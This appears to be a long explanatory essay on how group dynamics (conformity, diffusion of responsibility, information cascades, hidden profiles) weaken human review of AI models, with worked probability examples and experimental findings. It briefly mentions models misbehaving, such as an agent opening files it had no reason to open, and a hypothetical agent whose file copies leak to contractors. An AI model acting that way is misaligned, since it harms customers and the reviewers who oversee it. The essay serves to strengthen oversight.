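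In a third version, all three people in the room were real subjects. Someone reported the smoke in only 38% of these groups. If each subject had been as likely to report it as a subject alone in the room, the figure would have been 98%.

Students who stayed in the room often explained the smoke away as, for example, steam or vapour from the air conditioning. They probably judged how serious it was by watching their companions, who were doing the same. When everyone hides their uncertainty, each person sees only calm people. A group can therefore dismiss an alarm without anyone arguing against it, which could not happen in Asch's line-judging task.

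Early signs of misbehaviour in a model are often ambiguous. When GPT-4o seemed slightly off to OpenAI's testers, that could have meant a serious flaw or just a change of style. Those testers reported it, but another tester with a similarly vague impression might see experienced colleagues move on to the next item and reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that they had considered the behaviour and found nothing wrong.

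### When everyone assumes someone else will act

The smoke experiment mixes two influences. Students with companions could be reassured by their companions' calm, but they also shared the responsibility for raising the alarm. Under diffusion of responsibility, each person feels less obliged to act because others could act instead, even if no one knows what the others think.

Darley and Latané isolated this effect in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) by putting students in separate rooms. The students talked over an intercom, supposedly about the personal problems of college life. One voice, actually a recording, mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the listeners couldn't find out whether anyone else was getting help.

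Of the subjects who thought that only they could hear the seizure, 85% reported it before the victim's microphone cut out. The figure was 62% when they believed there was one other listener and 31% when they believed there were four. This drop cancels out the advantage of having more people. By the formula for independent reviewers, the chance that at least one person would report the seizure in that time is 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. Help also came later with five listeners than with one. After 45 seconds, the victim's chance of having been helped was about 50% with one listener and zero with five.

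The board member in the first section who leaves an objection to the biologist is an example of diffusion of responsibility if she stays silent because raising it seems to be the biologist's job. One version of the seizure experiment comes close to testing this. Subjects were told that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward. All five subjects still reported the seizure before the microphone cut out, so they showed no sign of leaving it to the student, but five people are too few to settle the question.

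Hiding members' opinions from each other can prevent conformity, but it may not prevent diffusion of responsibility, which occurred among Darley and Latané's subjects even though they knew nothing of each other's reactions. Making one named person responsible for reporting on each subject probably helps more with diffusion. OpenAI's training monitors page the safety, security and research teams together. This is a good way to reach someone quickly, but each team could wait for another to act unless one person has to respond.

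### Experts and invented scores

Nearly all these subjects were students. Experts might be more confident in their own judgment and care more about being right, but researchers have rarely been able to experiment on them. Boudreau notes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that there is little causal research even on scientific peer review.

*Social Influence among Experts* describes one such experiment, which Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues ran during a real competition for medical research funding. They recruited 277 faculty members at seven American medical schools to review 47 early-stage proposals. After the reviewers had scored the proposals independently, 247 of them saw scores attributed to other, anonymous reviewers. The researchers had invented these scores, setting them randomly above or below the reviewer's own, except at the ends of the scale, where only one direction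 was possible. Reviewers could then revise their scores. The funders used only the original scores, so the invented ones did not affect who received money.

Reviewers changed their scores 47% of the time, but this doesn't mean they conformed more than Asch's subjects did. Grant reviewers often disagree almost as much as chance would predict, so another expert's score is a good reason to reconsider. Teplitskiy said in Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'* that it is generally good to take other opinions into account. The experiment didn't independently measure the proposals' quality, so it can't show whether the changes made the scores more accurate.

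Reviewers lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. This difference is harder to justify, because another score, if it is useful evidence, should count as much when it is higher as when it is lower. The reviewers seem to have given extra weight to signs of a fault, whether they or someone else had found it.

This would be fairly good news for AI oversight, because it suggests that an expert who has found a serious flaw in a model will hold on to that view more firmly than a colleague will hold on to a favourable one. But the reviewers were anonymous and had already recorded their criticisms, and nobody was waiting to launch a product. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how an expert will act on a doubt they haven't yet mentioned.

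Among the reviewers, women changed their scores 13% more often than men, and very highly cited reviewers changed theirs 24% less often than the rest. If a panel uses only the revised scores, the people who change their scores least will have the most influence, whether or not they are the most accurate.

In another trial, Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether reviewers in a conference's discussions tended to follow whoever spoke first. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that the trial found no evidence that they did. These reviewers, too, had written their own reviews before the discussion, which may have made them less likely to follow the first speaker.

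### Groupthink

People often blame bad group decisions on "groupthink". The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory in 1972, using foreign-policy failures such as the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. He argued that close-knit groups value agreement so highly that they stop examining alternatives, especially if they are isolated from outsiders, under stress and led by someone who makes a preference known. Members then censor their own doubts, press others to do the same and mistake the resulting silence for unanimity.

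Janis's theory competes with the simpler explanations above because it makes closeness among members the main cause of silence. Asch's subjects had no particular loyalty to the group, and Darley and Latané's bystanders never met. If Janis is right, a board of old colleagues should be much more likely than a board of strangers to fail to report problems.

The experimental support for groupthink is weak. In 1977 Matie Flowers asked groups of students to solve a problem at a school. She varied whether the members were friends and whether the leader invited other views or pushed his own. Groups with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but friends did no worse than strangers. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in 1993 and concluded that most of the support came from case studies written after the event, and that experiments had not confirmed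 the full theory.

Case studies are a poor test of the theory because an investigator who knows that a decision ended badly will look for suppressed doubts, and most large decisions have some. Successful groups may have suppressed just as many. Deutsch and Gerard's prize experiment suggests that a common goal can increase conformity, but the people in their groups didn't know each other. The best-supported part of the theory is its advice that leaders keep their own views back at first, and a board can follow that advice without accepting the rest.

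### Release meetings and labelling teams

Asch's 36.8% doesn't estimate how often people in a release meeting will go along with the majority against what they see, because he arranged for everyone else to be wrong and his confederates gave no reasons. In a real meeting, the majority is often right. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment closer to a meeting, Mallinson and Hatemi's *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (2018), in which 58 people gave their views on a local political issue. After a face-to-face discussion of 30 to 45 minutes, 38% had changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read opposing information. Some may have wanted to fit in and others may have heard a good argument, but the percentages don't show how many changed for each reason.

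The evidence in release meetings is much less clear than Asch's lines. In the American studies, Bond and Smith found more conformity when the right and wrong lines were closer in length. Deutsch and Gerard's subjects also made more errors when they had to judge the lines from memory. So board members will probably conform more than Asch's subjects did, though more of that conformity may be justified.

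The effect of board members knowing each other is less clear. Bond and Smith found little difference between majorities of strangers and majorities of friends, although one Japanese study found much more conformity among friends. In the American studies, subjects conformed less to people they saw as outsiders, and a replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina included in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* found the same. Adding outsiders to a board might therefore reduce the pressure to agree, but the company's own staff might also find the outsiders easier to ignore.

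None of these experiments involved an employer. A student who contradicted Asch's confederates risked a few minutes of embarrassment, but an employee who delays a launch has to keep working with the same people. Employees are therefore probably more tempted to stay silent, except where they have seen earlier objections taken seriously.

Raters who never see each other's labels can't conform to them. They can feel pressure to conform if the software displays earlier labels or if the team meets to settle disagreements, and clear-cut cases then resemble Asch's line-judging task quite closely. Working separately doesn't prevent diffusion of responsibility, however, and a rater who knows that two others will read the same answer may read it less carefully. On a red team, a member whose attack works can repeat it in front of the others, so she needs less support than someone with only a vague suspicion.

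Companies can't measure conformity just by asking people about it. Asch's yielding subjects all underestimated how often they had given way, and subjects who had an ally denied that he was the reason they had stood firm. Darley and Latané's subjects said the other listeners had not affected them. Comparing what people say in public and in private would work better. Most experiments of this kind compare different groups of people, but *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* argues that comparing the same person's public and private answers is likely to be more sensitive. A board could ask members for a private written judgment before and after a meeting. A member who records a doubt beforehand, votes to approve, and records the same doubt afterwards has conformed. If the doubt has gone, she has changed her mind, and the board can ask her why.

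## Information cascades: when following others hides evidence

When two reviewers have approved a model, a third may sensibly drop her own doubt about it. The fourth reviewer then hears three approvals. If he reasons as she did, he will approve the model regardless of what he found, and so will everyone after him.

What economists call an information cascade begins when earlier choices outweigh anything one person could have learned privately, so the next person's best choice is the same whatever their own evidence suggests. From then on, people's choices reveal nothing about their evidence.

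Conformity driven by fear of disapproval can produce the same run of approvals, but in a cascade everyone honestly gives the verdict they think is most likely to be right. A secret ballot would therefore not stop a cascade if the voters already knew how their colleagues had voted.

### Nine reviewers in a row

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how easily a group can settle on the wrong answer this way. Its simplest model applies to an oversight panel as follows.

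Suppose nine reviewers judge the same model update, one after another. The update is equally likely to be flawed or sound. Each reviewer runs a private test that gives a worrying result for 70% of flawed updates and 30% of sound ones. The test results are independent of one another, given whether the update is flawed. Each reviewer then says "flag" or "pass", wanting only to be right. Later reviewers hear the earlier verdicts but not the earlier test results. A reviewer who thinks the update is equally likely to be flawed or sound tosses a coin.

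Suppose the update is flawed. Amy goes first and has only her own test to rely on, so her verdict reveals her result. Ben goes second. If his result matches Amy's, he repeats her verdict. If it doesn't, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin. The chance that they both flag the update is

$$0.7\times0.7+\tfrac12\times0.7\times0.3=59.5\%$$

and the chance that they both pass it is

$$0.3\times0.3+\tfrac12\times0.3\times0.7=19.5\%$$

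In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree.

Suppose that Amy and Ben have both passed the update, but Cara, who goes third, gets a worrying result. She knows that Amy's result was reassuring and that Ben's probably was too, though he may have tossed a coin. Their two passes make it 75% likely that the update is sound, and Cara's own result lowers this only to 57%, so she passes it. She would also have passed it after a reassuring result, so the fourth reviewer learns nothing from her verdict. He and the five reviewers after him are in the same position as Cara.

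If Amy and Ben disagree, their verdicts cancel out and Cara starts afresh, as Amy did. The process repeats until two reviewers in such a pair agree. The chance that the panel ends up in the wrong cascade is therefore

$$\frac{0.195}{0.195+0.595}\approx 25\%$$

One reviewer working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so hearing the earlier verdicts helps very little. If the nine reviewers had voted without hearing each other, their majority would have been wrong only 10% of the time. The tests are the same in both cases, but when reviewers give their verdicts in sequence, most of the results don't affect the panel's decision. If Amy and Ben both get reassuring results, the panel passes the flawed update even if the other seven results are all worrying.

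The record of such a meeting is also misleading. Nine passes would make it 99.95% likely that the update was sound if they were independent, but when given in sequence they make it only 75% likely, the same as after the first two.

A more accurate first reviewer can make the panel wrong more often. If Amy's test is right 72% of the time and everyone knows it, Ben copies her when their results conflict instead of flipping a coin, because her result is slightly stronger evidence. Everyone else copies her too, so the panel is wrong 28% of the time instead of 25%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review of the field, calls people like Amy "fashion leaders".

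Cascades are easier to break than conformity because people in a cascade know that it rests on little evidence. If someone publishes a single worrying test result after a run of passes, the chance that the update is sound falls from 75% to 57%. The next reviewer who gets a worrying result of her own will then flag the update. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that agreement based on fear of sanctions, by contrast, becomes more robust the longer it lasts. So if a board changes course as soon as it sees one new log excerpt, its members were probably not silent out of fear.

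The model also depends on coarse answers. If Cara reported a 57% chance that the update was sound, instead of just "pass", everyone could work out that her result was worrying, since a reassuring one would have led her to report 88%. But a group can settle on a wrong answer even when its members have endless options, as in the economist Abhijit Banerjee's model, also published in 1992. People in his model pick a point on a line, and only the exact right point earns anything, so copying someone's choice is better than picking a point close to it. A red team that has to guess which of many components contains a flaw is in a somewhat similar position.

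### When the problem is rare

Laboratory experiments can use even odds, but most things an oversight panel reviews are harmless. Suppose only 5% of updates are flawed and the tests are still right 70% of the time. A reviewer flags an update only if she thinks a flaw is more likely than not. The odds of a flaw start at 1 to 19. A worrying result is 7/3 times as likely from a flawed update as from a sound one, so each independent worrying result multiplies the odds by 7/3.

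| Worrying results, with no reassuring ones | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 5 | 78% |

A reviewer with a worrying result puts the chance of a flaw at 11% and reasonably says "pass". If four reviewers all have worrying results, a flaw is more likely than not, but the panel records four passes.

In this example it makes no difference whether the reviewers hear each other. When they vote in sequence, Amy passes the update whatever her test shows, so the cascade begins with her. Every reviewer would also pass it in a secret, simultaneous vote. A panel of any size would therefore miss every flaw, but it would still judge 95% of updates correctly because 95% are sound. If the nine reviewers instead pooled their test results and flagged an update whenever a flaw was more likely than not, they would need at least seven worrying results to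 flag it. They would catch 46% of flaws and wrongly flag 0.4% of sound updates.

The panel could ask reviewers to flag any update with at least a 10% chance of a flaw, which is sensible if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Amy would then flag the update after a worrying result. But if she gets a reassuring result and passes it, a worrying result only brings Ben's estimate back to 5%, so he passes it too. One pass is now enough to start a cascade. Reviewers who follow this rule in sequence catch 62% of flaws and wrongly flag 11% of sound updates. If they pooled nine test results and applied the same 10% threshold, they would catch 90% of flaws and wrongly flag 10% of sound updates.

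Panels should therefore collect evidence or probabilities, not only verdicts. In this example, a doubtful reviewer would report 11% and a reassured one 2%, so whoever combines the reports could tell them apart. Multiplying the odds, as in the table, gives the correct figure of 61% for four reports of 11%, whereas averaging them gives 11%.

Multiplying the four reviewers' results is valid only if their tests are conditionally independent, and they aren't if all four reviewers relied on the same misleading summary. A probability doesn't show what it was based on, so it helps if each reviewer also writes down what she saw, such as an agent opening a file it had no reason to open. Notes also help because few people can tell an 11% chance from a 5% one unaided.

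### Balls and urns

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They secretly picked one of two urns. One had two white balls and one black, and the other had two black and one white, so the colour of a ball drawn at random pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. Participants took turns to draw a ball, look at it in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it was. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early announcements made it rational to ignore one's own ball, and some led participants to choose the wrong urn.

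Later work suggested that people follow others less than they should. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 such experiments. When the best choice was to follow others against their own signal, participants chose wrongly more than half the time. The average participant gave up her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although she should have done so once they passed 1 to 1.

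Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) disputed the size of this effect in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper of almost the same title. They pointed out that Weizsäcker had estimated the quality of the signals from the data. A signal that is right 70% of the time might by chance be right in only 60% of a small set of rounds, and participants who knew the true rate couldn't have allowed for the difference. They used the true rates instead, on 30,683 decisions that largely overlapped with Weizsäcker's.

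| When following others was best | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How often participants did so | 44% | 60% |
| Chance of being wrong at which half gave up their own signal | 68% | 61% |

Participants still trusted their own signals too much, but they earned 87% of what they could have in these situations, and 93% when it was best to trust their own signal.

This stubbornness makes the individual slightly less accurate but helps the group. Cara thought it 57% likely that the two passes before her were right. At that level, the average participant in either analysis would have trusted their own test and flagged the update, giving later reviewers Cara's evidence. If Ben and others in his position also trusted their own results instead of tossing a coin, the share of wrong cascades would fall from 25% to about 16%. It would stay above the 10% for independent voting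 because two passes would then be stronger evidence. Cara would think they were 70% likely to be right, which is enough to persuade most people.

People with unusually good evidence seem to make the opposite mistake. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) gave some participants signals that were right 86% of the time and showed them the guesses of people whose signals were right 67% of the time. A run of identical guesses, however long, reflected at most two of the weaker signals. Two weaker signals give odds of 4 to 1 and one better signal gives 6 to 1, so the well-informed participants should always have trusted their own. But when the guesses against their signal had a lead of four or more, the average well-informed participant followed the majority, and would have done better without seeing the guesses.

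That result matters more for AI oversight than the average across all participants. A company puts a biologist on a review board because she may recognise a danger that nobody else can. If she hears four colleagues approve the model first, she may treat their verdicts as four separate pieces of evidence when they amount to one or two.

Rank can add to the effect. Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber (2016), in *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making*, found that students put too much weight on their own signal in the urn task. When the researchers framed the task as a medical decision, participants gave extra weight to the judgment of a higher-ranking colleague, especially when it contradicted their own information. This is partly deference rather than a pure cascade, but a review board with senior and junior members would have both deference and cascades.

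Experienced professionals can also follow others into error. In a cascade experiment reported in *Information Cascades* (Alevy, Haigh and List, 2006), some market professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own signals.

Payment can also encourage cascades. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, observed substantial cascades when they rewarded people for matching others' answers. A company would create a similar incentive if it scored raters on how often they agree and let them see each other's labels.

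### One vote on a news site

Cascades are hard to tell from ordinary agreement outside the laboratory, because a comment with many early up-votes may simply be good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, solved this by planting votes at random on a site where readers vote comments up or down. MIT News reports that the experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments.

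A planted up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and it raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. A planted down-vote led some readers to vote the comment down too, but even more readers corrected it with up-votes, so it had no lasting effect on the rating. The up-vote effect appeared for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT or general news.

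Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, concluded that at least part of the planted votes' effect came from changing people's opinions, rather than from changing who voted. He wrote that the planted votes drew more people into voting, but that the researchers found little evidence that they drew in a different kind of person.

These readers were not in a cascade in the strict sense, since most still voted partly on their own view and a comment has no correct rating. But the experiment shows that one arbitrary early vote can have a lasting effect, even among strangers who never meet. Labelling software that displays a running score could have the same effect.

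If the difference between up-votes and down-votes carried over to AI oversight, an early "pass" would persist, while an early "flag" would attract people who wanted to correct it, which would be bad for oversight. The evidence that it would carry over is mixed. Duncan Watts, who has studied social influence, told MIT News that the difference would be easier to explain if the site's users were generally inclined to be positive, and the experiment found that they did tend to vote up. The grant reviewers who saw invented scores instead gave more weight to bad ones. Which verdict persists may therefore depend on which one the group usually gives. A labelling group that passes 98% of answers probably resembles the news site more than the grant panel.

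### Where cascades are likely

The 25% figure in the worked example probably overstates the danger for a board that meets and talks. Board members give reasons as well as verdicts, and in the model a group that can see everyone's evidence eventually gets the right answer. Real people also give their own signals more weight than the model assumes. The conference trial on first speakers fits this view, though only weakly.

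Cascades are more likely when people pass on verdicts without the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a paper that two journals have rejected. A referee at a third journal who knows this but hasn't seen the earlier reports has good reason to expect a weak paper. Approval chains inside a company can work the same way. If a test team, a safety group and an executive sign off in turn, and each sees little more than the previous signature, the third signature may add almost no new evidence.

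The rare-problem example is different because it involves no imitation. Reviewers who trust only their own evidence will still say "pass" when they think there is an 11% chance of a flaw, so people's reluctance to follow others does not prevent this loss of evidence. For most oversight panels, this is probably a larger danger than imitation.

### When only flags are visible

In many incident queues, staff can see the reports others have filed but not how many people looked at the same behaviour and decided not to report it. An engineer who notices something odd in an agent's log and finds no reports about it can't tell whether she is the first person to look at it or the twentieth.

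Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck studied this situation in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information* with 195 participants, mostly students at University College London. In groups of 3, 10 or 19, participants took turns judging whether a project was good or bad. Both were equally likely at the start, and each participant received a private signal that was right 70% of the time. They could see how many people before them had said "good", but not how many had said "bad", and they didn't know their own place in the sequence. Saying "good" therefore corresponds to filing a report, and saying "bad" to staying silent.

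In theory, an empty queue should never stop people from reporting what they see. If everyone who found the queue empty kept quiet, it would stay empty whether or not there was a problem, so its emptiness would mean nothing and each person would do best to trust her own signal. Cavatorta and colleagues proved that trusting one's own signal is the best policy whatever the others do. But the advantage is tiny in a large group. If everyone else behaves as the theory assumes, the odds favour reporting by only 1.03 to 1 for a person in a group of ten who has a positive signal and sees an empty queue.

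| Group size | Reported a positive signal when nobody else visibly had | Correct answers, in theory | Correct answers, in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 72% | 66% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% | 61% |
| 19 | 41% | 75% | 63% |

In the two larger groups, participants stayed silent more often than not when their signal favoured reporting and they saw no reports from others. In just over half of such situations, they would have stayed silent whichever signal they received. Because so many people with positive signals said nothing, an empty queue was weaker evidence that all was well than the theory implied. The actual odds in favour of reporting were about 1.6 to 1 in groups of ten, so people lost more by staying silent than they would have in theory.

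A participant who always followed her own signal would have been right 70% of the time. In all three group sizes, participants who could see the queue did worse.

This complicates the finding that people trust their own signals too much. They do so when they can see a clear sequence of choices, but these participants gave a positive signal too little weight when they could see only that nobody had acted. This underweighting is likely to be worse in a real incident queue. Serious problems are rare, which gives engineers another reason to doubt their own signals. Engineers may also assume that reporting is someone else's job, whereas the experiment paid each participant for her own correct answer.

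A company could make silence easier to interpret by recording how many people examined each case and what they concluded. But displaying those passes in the queue could start a cascade like the one Amy and Ben started. It would be safer to ask everyone who opens a case for a short note and a rough probability before showing them what others wrote.

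## Hidden profiles: when no single reviewer holds enough evidence

Notes and probabilities help a panel when each reviewer has seen something that worries her at least a little. Some problems worry nobody, because each reviewer has only one piece of the evidence and that piece looks harmless on its own. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The facts that all members have before the discussion ("shared" facts) favour a wrong answer, and the right answer shows only when members combine facts that each of them alone has ("unshared" facts).

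### Three harmless facts

Suppose Dora, Emil and Fay review a coding agent before its release. All three know from the test results that the agent never sent a customer's file to an outside address in 1,000 trials. Dora also knows that the agent copies customers' files into a temporary folder while it works. Emil knows that the company backs up that folder to a server every hour. Fay knows that outside contractors can read the server.

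Programs routinely use temporary folders, companies are supposed to make backups, and contractors can safely read a server that has nothing private on it. But together these facts mean that outsiders can read customers' files. The tests missed this because they recorded only what the agent itself sent.

If the three reviewers vote separately, they all pass the agent, however independent their votes are. Even a rule that a single flag stops the release won't help, because no reviewer has a reason to raise one. Each reviewer's $p$ is zero for this flaw, so the chance that at least one reviewer notices it, $1-(1-p)^n$, is zero for a panel of any size.

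Asking for probabilities doesn't help either. It worked in the earlier example with rare flaws because each worrying test result slightly raised the estimate of the reviewer who saw it. Dora's fact doesn't raise her estimate at all, because she doesn't know where the folder's contents go. The panel has to pool the facts themselves, so members must communicate, despite the risks of conformity and cascades.

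### An election with a hidden best candidate

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the standard experiment in 1985. Members of a group choose among three candidates for political office. Each candidate has 16 characteristics, but each member learns only ten of them. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes repeated the experiment with groups of four students and some of the original profiles. Unlike in the original, students earned $1 for each good characteristic of the candidate their group chose and lost 50 cents for each bad one.

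In one version, all four members should start out preferring candidate B, although A is much better:

| Candidate | What each member learns | All 16 characteristics | Apparent value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad | 8 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad | $0 | $6 |
| B | 4 good, 5 neutral, 1 bad | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad | $3.50 | $2 |
| C | 1 good, 8 neutral, 1 bad | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad | $0.50 | $2 |

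Everyone knows all of A's bad characteristics, but each member knows a different two of its eight good ones. Everyone also knows B's good characteristics, but each member knows a different bad one.

Adding up the members' ratings would not reveal this. The four ratings of B total $14 and the four ratings of A total $0, because each shared fact is counted four times and each unshared fact once. To correct the totals, someone would have to know which facts each rating was based on.

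Before the discussion, 67% of Stasser and Titus's subjects preferred the wrong candidate, whom their information favoured. In a repeat with money at stake, 90% did. The students had three minutes to study their information, then handed it in and wrote down what they remembered. They discussed the candidates for five minutes and voted by secret ballot. Only two of 18 groups chose the best candidate, fewer than expected from guessing.

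When students could take their information sheets into the discussion, all 12 groups found the best candidate. These rounds always came last, so the students had some practice by then, but practice is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. The easiest precaution for a review board is therefore to have members bring their notes and logs to the meeting instead of relying on memory.

### What comes up in a discussion

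Even people with good memories and no bias will tend to discuss what they all know. Suppose each of $n$ members independently mentions any given fact they know with probability $p$. An unshared fact then comes up with probability $p$, but a shared one comes up with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, the same formula as for noticing a problem. With three members and $p=0.3$, that is 66% for a shared fact and 30% for an unshared one. Dora, Emil and Fay need all three of their unshared facts to come up, and the chance of that is $0.3^3$, or under 3%. Even if each of them were 80% likely to mention a given fact, the chance would be only 51%. In a panel of eight with $p=0.3$, a shared fact would come up 94% of the time, and an unshared one still 30% of the time. Larger panels therefore have more repetitive discussions unless the extra members bring facts of their own.

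The same calculation explains much of the failure in the election experiment. Suppose each student remembers a fraction $p$ of what she read and mentions all of it. On average, A looks better than B in the discussion only if

$$8p-2\bigl(1-(1-p)^4\bigr) > 4\bigl(1-(1-p)^4\bigr)-2p$$

This requires $p$ to be above 58%, but the students remembered about 33%. At that rate, the facts mentioned would on average put A at $1.05 and B at $2.54, so groups that honestly shared everything they remembered would still usually have chosen the wrong candidate.

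Lightle and colleagues then made the task easier by giving each candidate seven characteristics, of which each student learned four. Students now remembered 85% of their information correctly. The researchers' model predicted that 78% of groups would find the best candidate, but only 35% did. The main cause seems to have been wrong memories. Three other students can correct a mistake about a shared fact, but nobody can correct a student who misremembers a fact that only she was given. The researchers also think groups talk so much about shared facts partly because this is how members notice contradictions, so some of that repetition is useful.

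*'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lu, Yuan and McLeod, who combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in 2012, found a correlation of 0.56 between the quality of a group's decision and how much of its unshared information it pooled. The correlation between decision quality and the proportion of the discussion that concerned unshared information was only 0.25. A chair should therefore probably worry less about how long a meeting spends on familiar points than about whether each member's own observations have come up at all. These are correlations, though, and more careful groups may both share more and decide better.

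### Preferences before facts

Groups also fail because their members trade preferences instead of facts. If everyone begins a meeting by saying which way they lean, they may spend the rest of it negotiating. In a hidden profile, almost nobody leans towards the right answer at the start, so hardly anyone argues for it.

Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt tested this in 2010 by giving people invented information about their fellow group members' preferences. Nicholson and colleagues report that 28% of these people solved the hidden profile, compared with 61% of people who learned nothing about the others' preferences. People who learned the preferences did worse even when one of those preferences was for the right answer.

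Even if members shared every fact and nobody negotiated, they would still judge new information partly by whether it fits the view they already hold. Psychologists call this the individual preference effect, and it needn't be deliberate. Someone may reasonably examine a fact that contradicts her view more closely than one that confirms it. But she then finds more weaknesses in the facts against her view, so they come to seem less reliable.

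Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, separated this effect from anything that happens in a group. They asked students to choose between three applicants for a professorship, using three lists of information. Together the lists clearly favoured one applicant, but each list alone favoured someone else.

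| How people received the information | Chose the best applicant |
|---|---|
| One list, then a first choice, then the other two lists | 25% |
| All three lists at once | 78% |
| One list each, then a discussion in groups of three | 7% of groups |

People in the first two rows worked alone and ended up with the same three lists. The only important difference was that some had stated a preference after reading one of them. The researchers had also labelled that list "your information", which may have made people more attached to it.

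An earlier experiment in the same paper helps to rule out another explanation, that people stick to a view because others confirm the facts behind it. Students read the record of an imaginary discussion in which every fact came out. The other speakers' information supported some students' initial preferences but not others'. In both groups, 58% kept their original wrong choice.

Faulmüller and colleagues used the 25% to estimate how well groups could do if they shared everything. If one member who sees the right answer can always persuade the other two, a group of three fails only when all three get it wrong, which happens $0.75^3$, or 42%, of the time. The claim that almost half of groups would fail even after a full exchange is based on this calculation. If the majority decides instead, 84% would fail. But the 25% comes from just four people out of 16, so the true value of the 42% estimate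 could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 80%.

These results seem to conflict with the 12 successes out of 12 among students who kept their information sheets. The most likely reason is that those students had a formula, so they could calculate the answer once they had shared the facts. The people choosing a professor had to decide how much each trait mattered, so their first impressions could influence the choice. A board that decides whether safeguards are good enough is more like the people choosing a professor. It could make its task more like the students' by agreeing on some criteria in advance, for instance that it will block a release if outsiders have any way to read customers' files.

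In Deutsch and Gerard's research on conformity, subjects resisted the majority much better after writing down their own answers. But panel members who write down a verdict based only on the developer's report may then discount what their colleagues add. To avoid both conformity and this discounting, members could first write down what they have seen, then read each other's observations, and only then record a private verdict.

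### What helps

Researchers have tried many ways of helping groups solve hidden profiles. Nicholson and colleagues sort them by whether they led groups to exchange more information and whether they also improved the decision:

| Change | Better exchange of information | Better decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the size of the group | No | No |
| Making the group answerable to an outside audience | No | No |
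| Training members to be vigilant about information | Yes | No |
| Telling members who knows what | Yes | Yes |
| Making the group rank all the options | Yes | Yes |
| Including a member who disagrees at the start | Yes | Yes |

Outside accountability failed, so regulators who tell a board that someone will examine its decision may make its members more anxious without making them better at combining what they know.

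Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt asked some face-to-face groups to exchange facts about the options before members said which they preferred. Of these groups, 40% found the right answer, compared with 7% of groups that began with preferences. A review board could adopt this rule immediately with almost no effort. Most groups that followed it still got the wrong answer, as one would expect if members keep the first impressions they brought to the meeting.

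Telling members who knows what should suit oversight panels particularly well, because their members often have different jobs. If Dora knows that Emil is responsible for storage, she can ask him what happens to the temporary folder. Members also know whose silence to question. If Fay is responsible for server access and hasn't mentioned it, the others can ask her about it, because nobody else will bring it up.

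The evidence on initial disagreement is encouraging but less consistent. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2006 that dissent improved decisions in hidden profiles. In the shorter election task, four of eight groups found the best candidate when their members were initially split between the two wrong ones. When most members initially favored the same wrong candidate, two of eight groups succeeded in each of two rounds. But in the longer task, none of the groups that had to rely on memory succeeded in either situation. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that a dissenter may help even when she is wrong, as Asch's dissenters did. Sincerity may matter, since assigning each member an option to defend brought out more unshared facts without improving decisions.

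A panel needs members with different backgrounds because people who all know the same things have nothing to pool. But *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's meta-analysis of 72 studies covering 4,795 groups, found that members of more varied groups shared less information. A chemist and a security engineer, for example, may each assume that their observations would bore or confuse the other. The analysis also found that groups shared more when their discussions were structured, such as by a format that ensured everyone took part. The more varied a panel is, therefore, the less it should rely on free conversation.

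Pooling facts may not be enough for a case like Dora's. In the election and hiring tasks, people only have to add up good and bad points, whereas Dora, Emil and Fay have to notice that three unremarkable facts fit together. If each of them lists 20 observations, there are 8,000 ways to take one from each list, and only one of those combinations reveals the leak. Longer lists are more likely to contain the crucial facts, but they also make it harder to see how those facts connect.

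Working backwards from the harm is easier. Nicholson and colleagues tested a method related to the "premortem", in which a group imagines that its decision has gone badly wrong and explains why. In a hiring task, the method improved information exchange and the final decisions. Dora's panel could assume that a stranger had obtained a customer's files and ask how. Someone would soon ask where the agent keeps copies of files, and the panel would see that Dora's fact matters.

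### Are hidden profiles artificial?

Researchers design these tasks so that the shared facts mislead. Outside the laboratory, the shared facts often support the right decision, and a group that considers only those facts can still decide well. Two successes in 18 is therefore not an estimate of how often real panels succeed. Nobody knows what share of the flaws in AI systems are hidden profiles.

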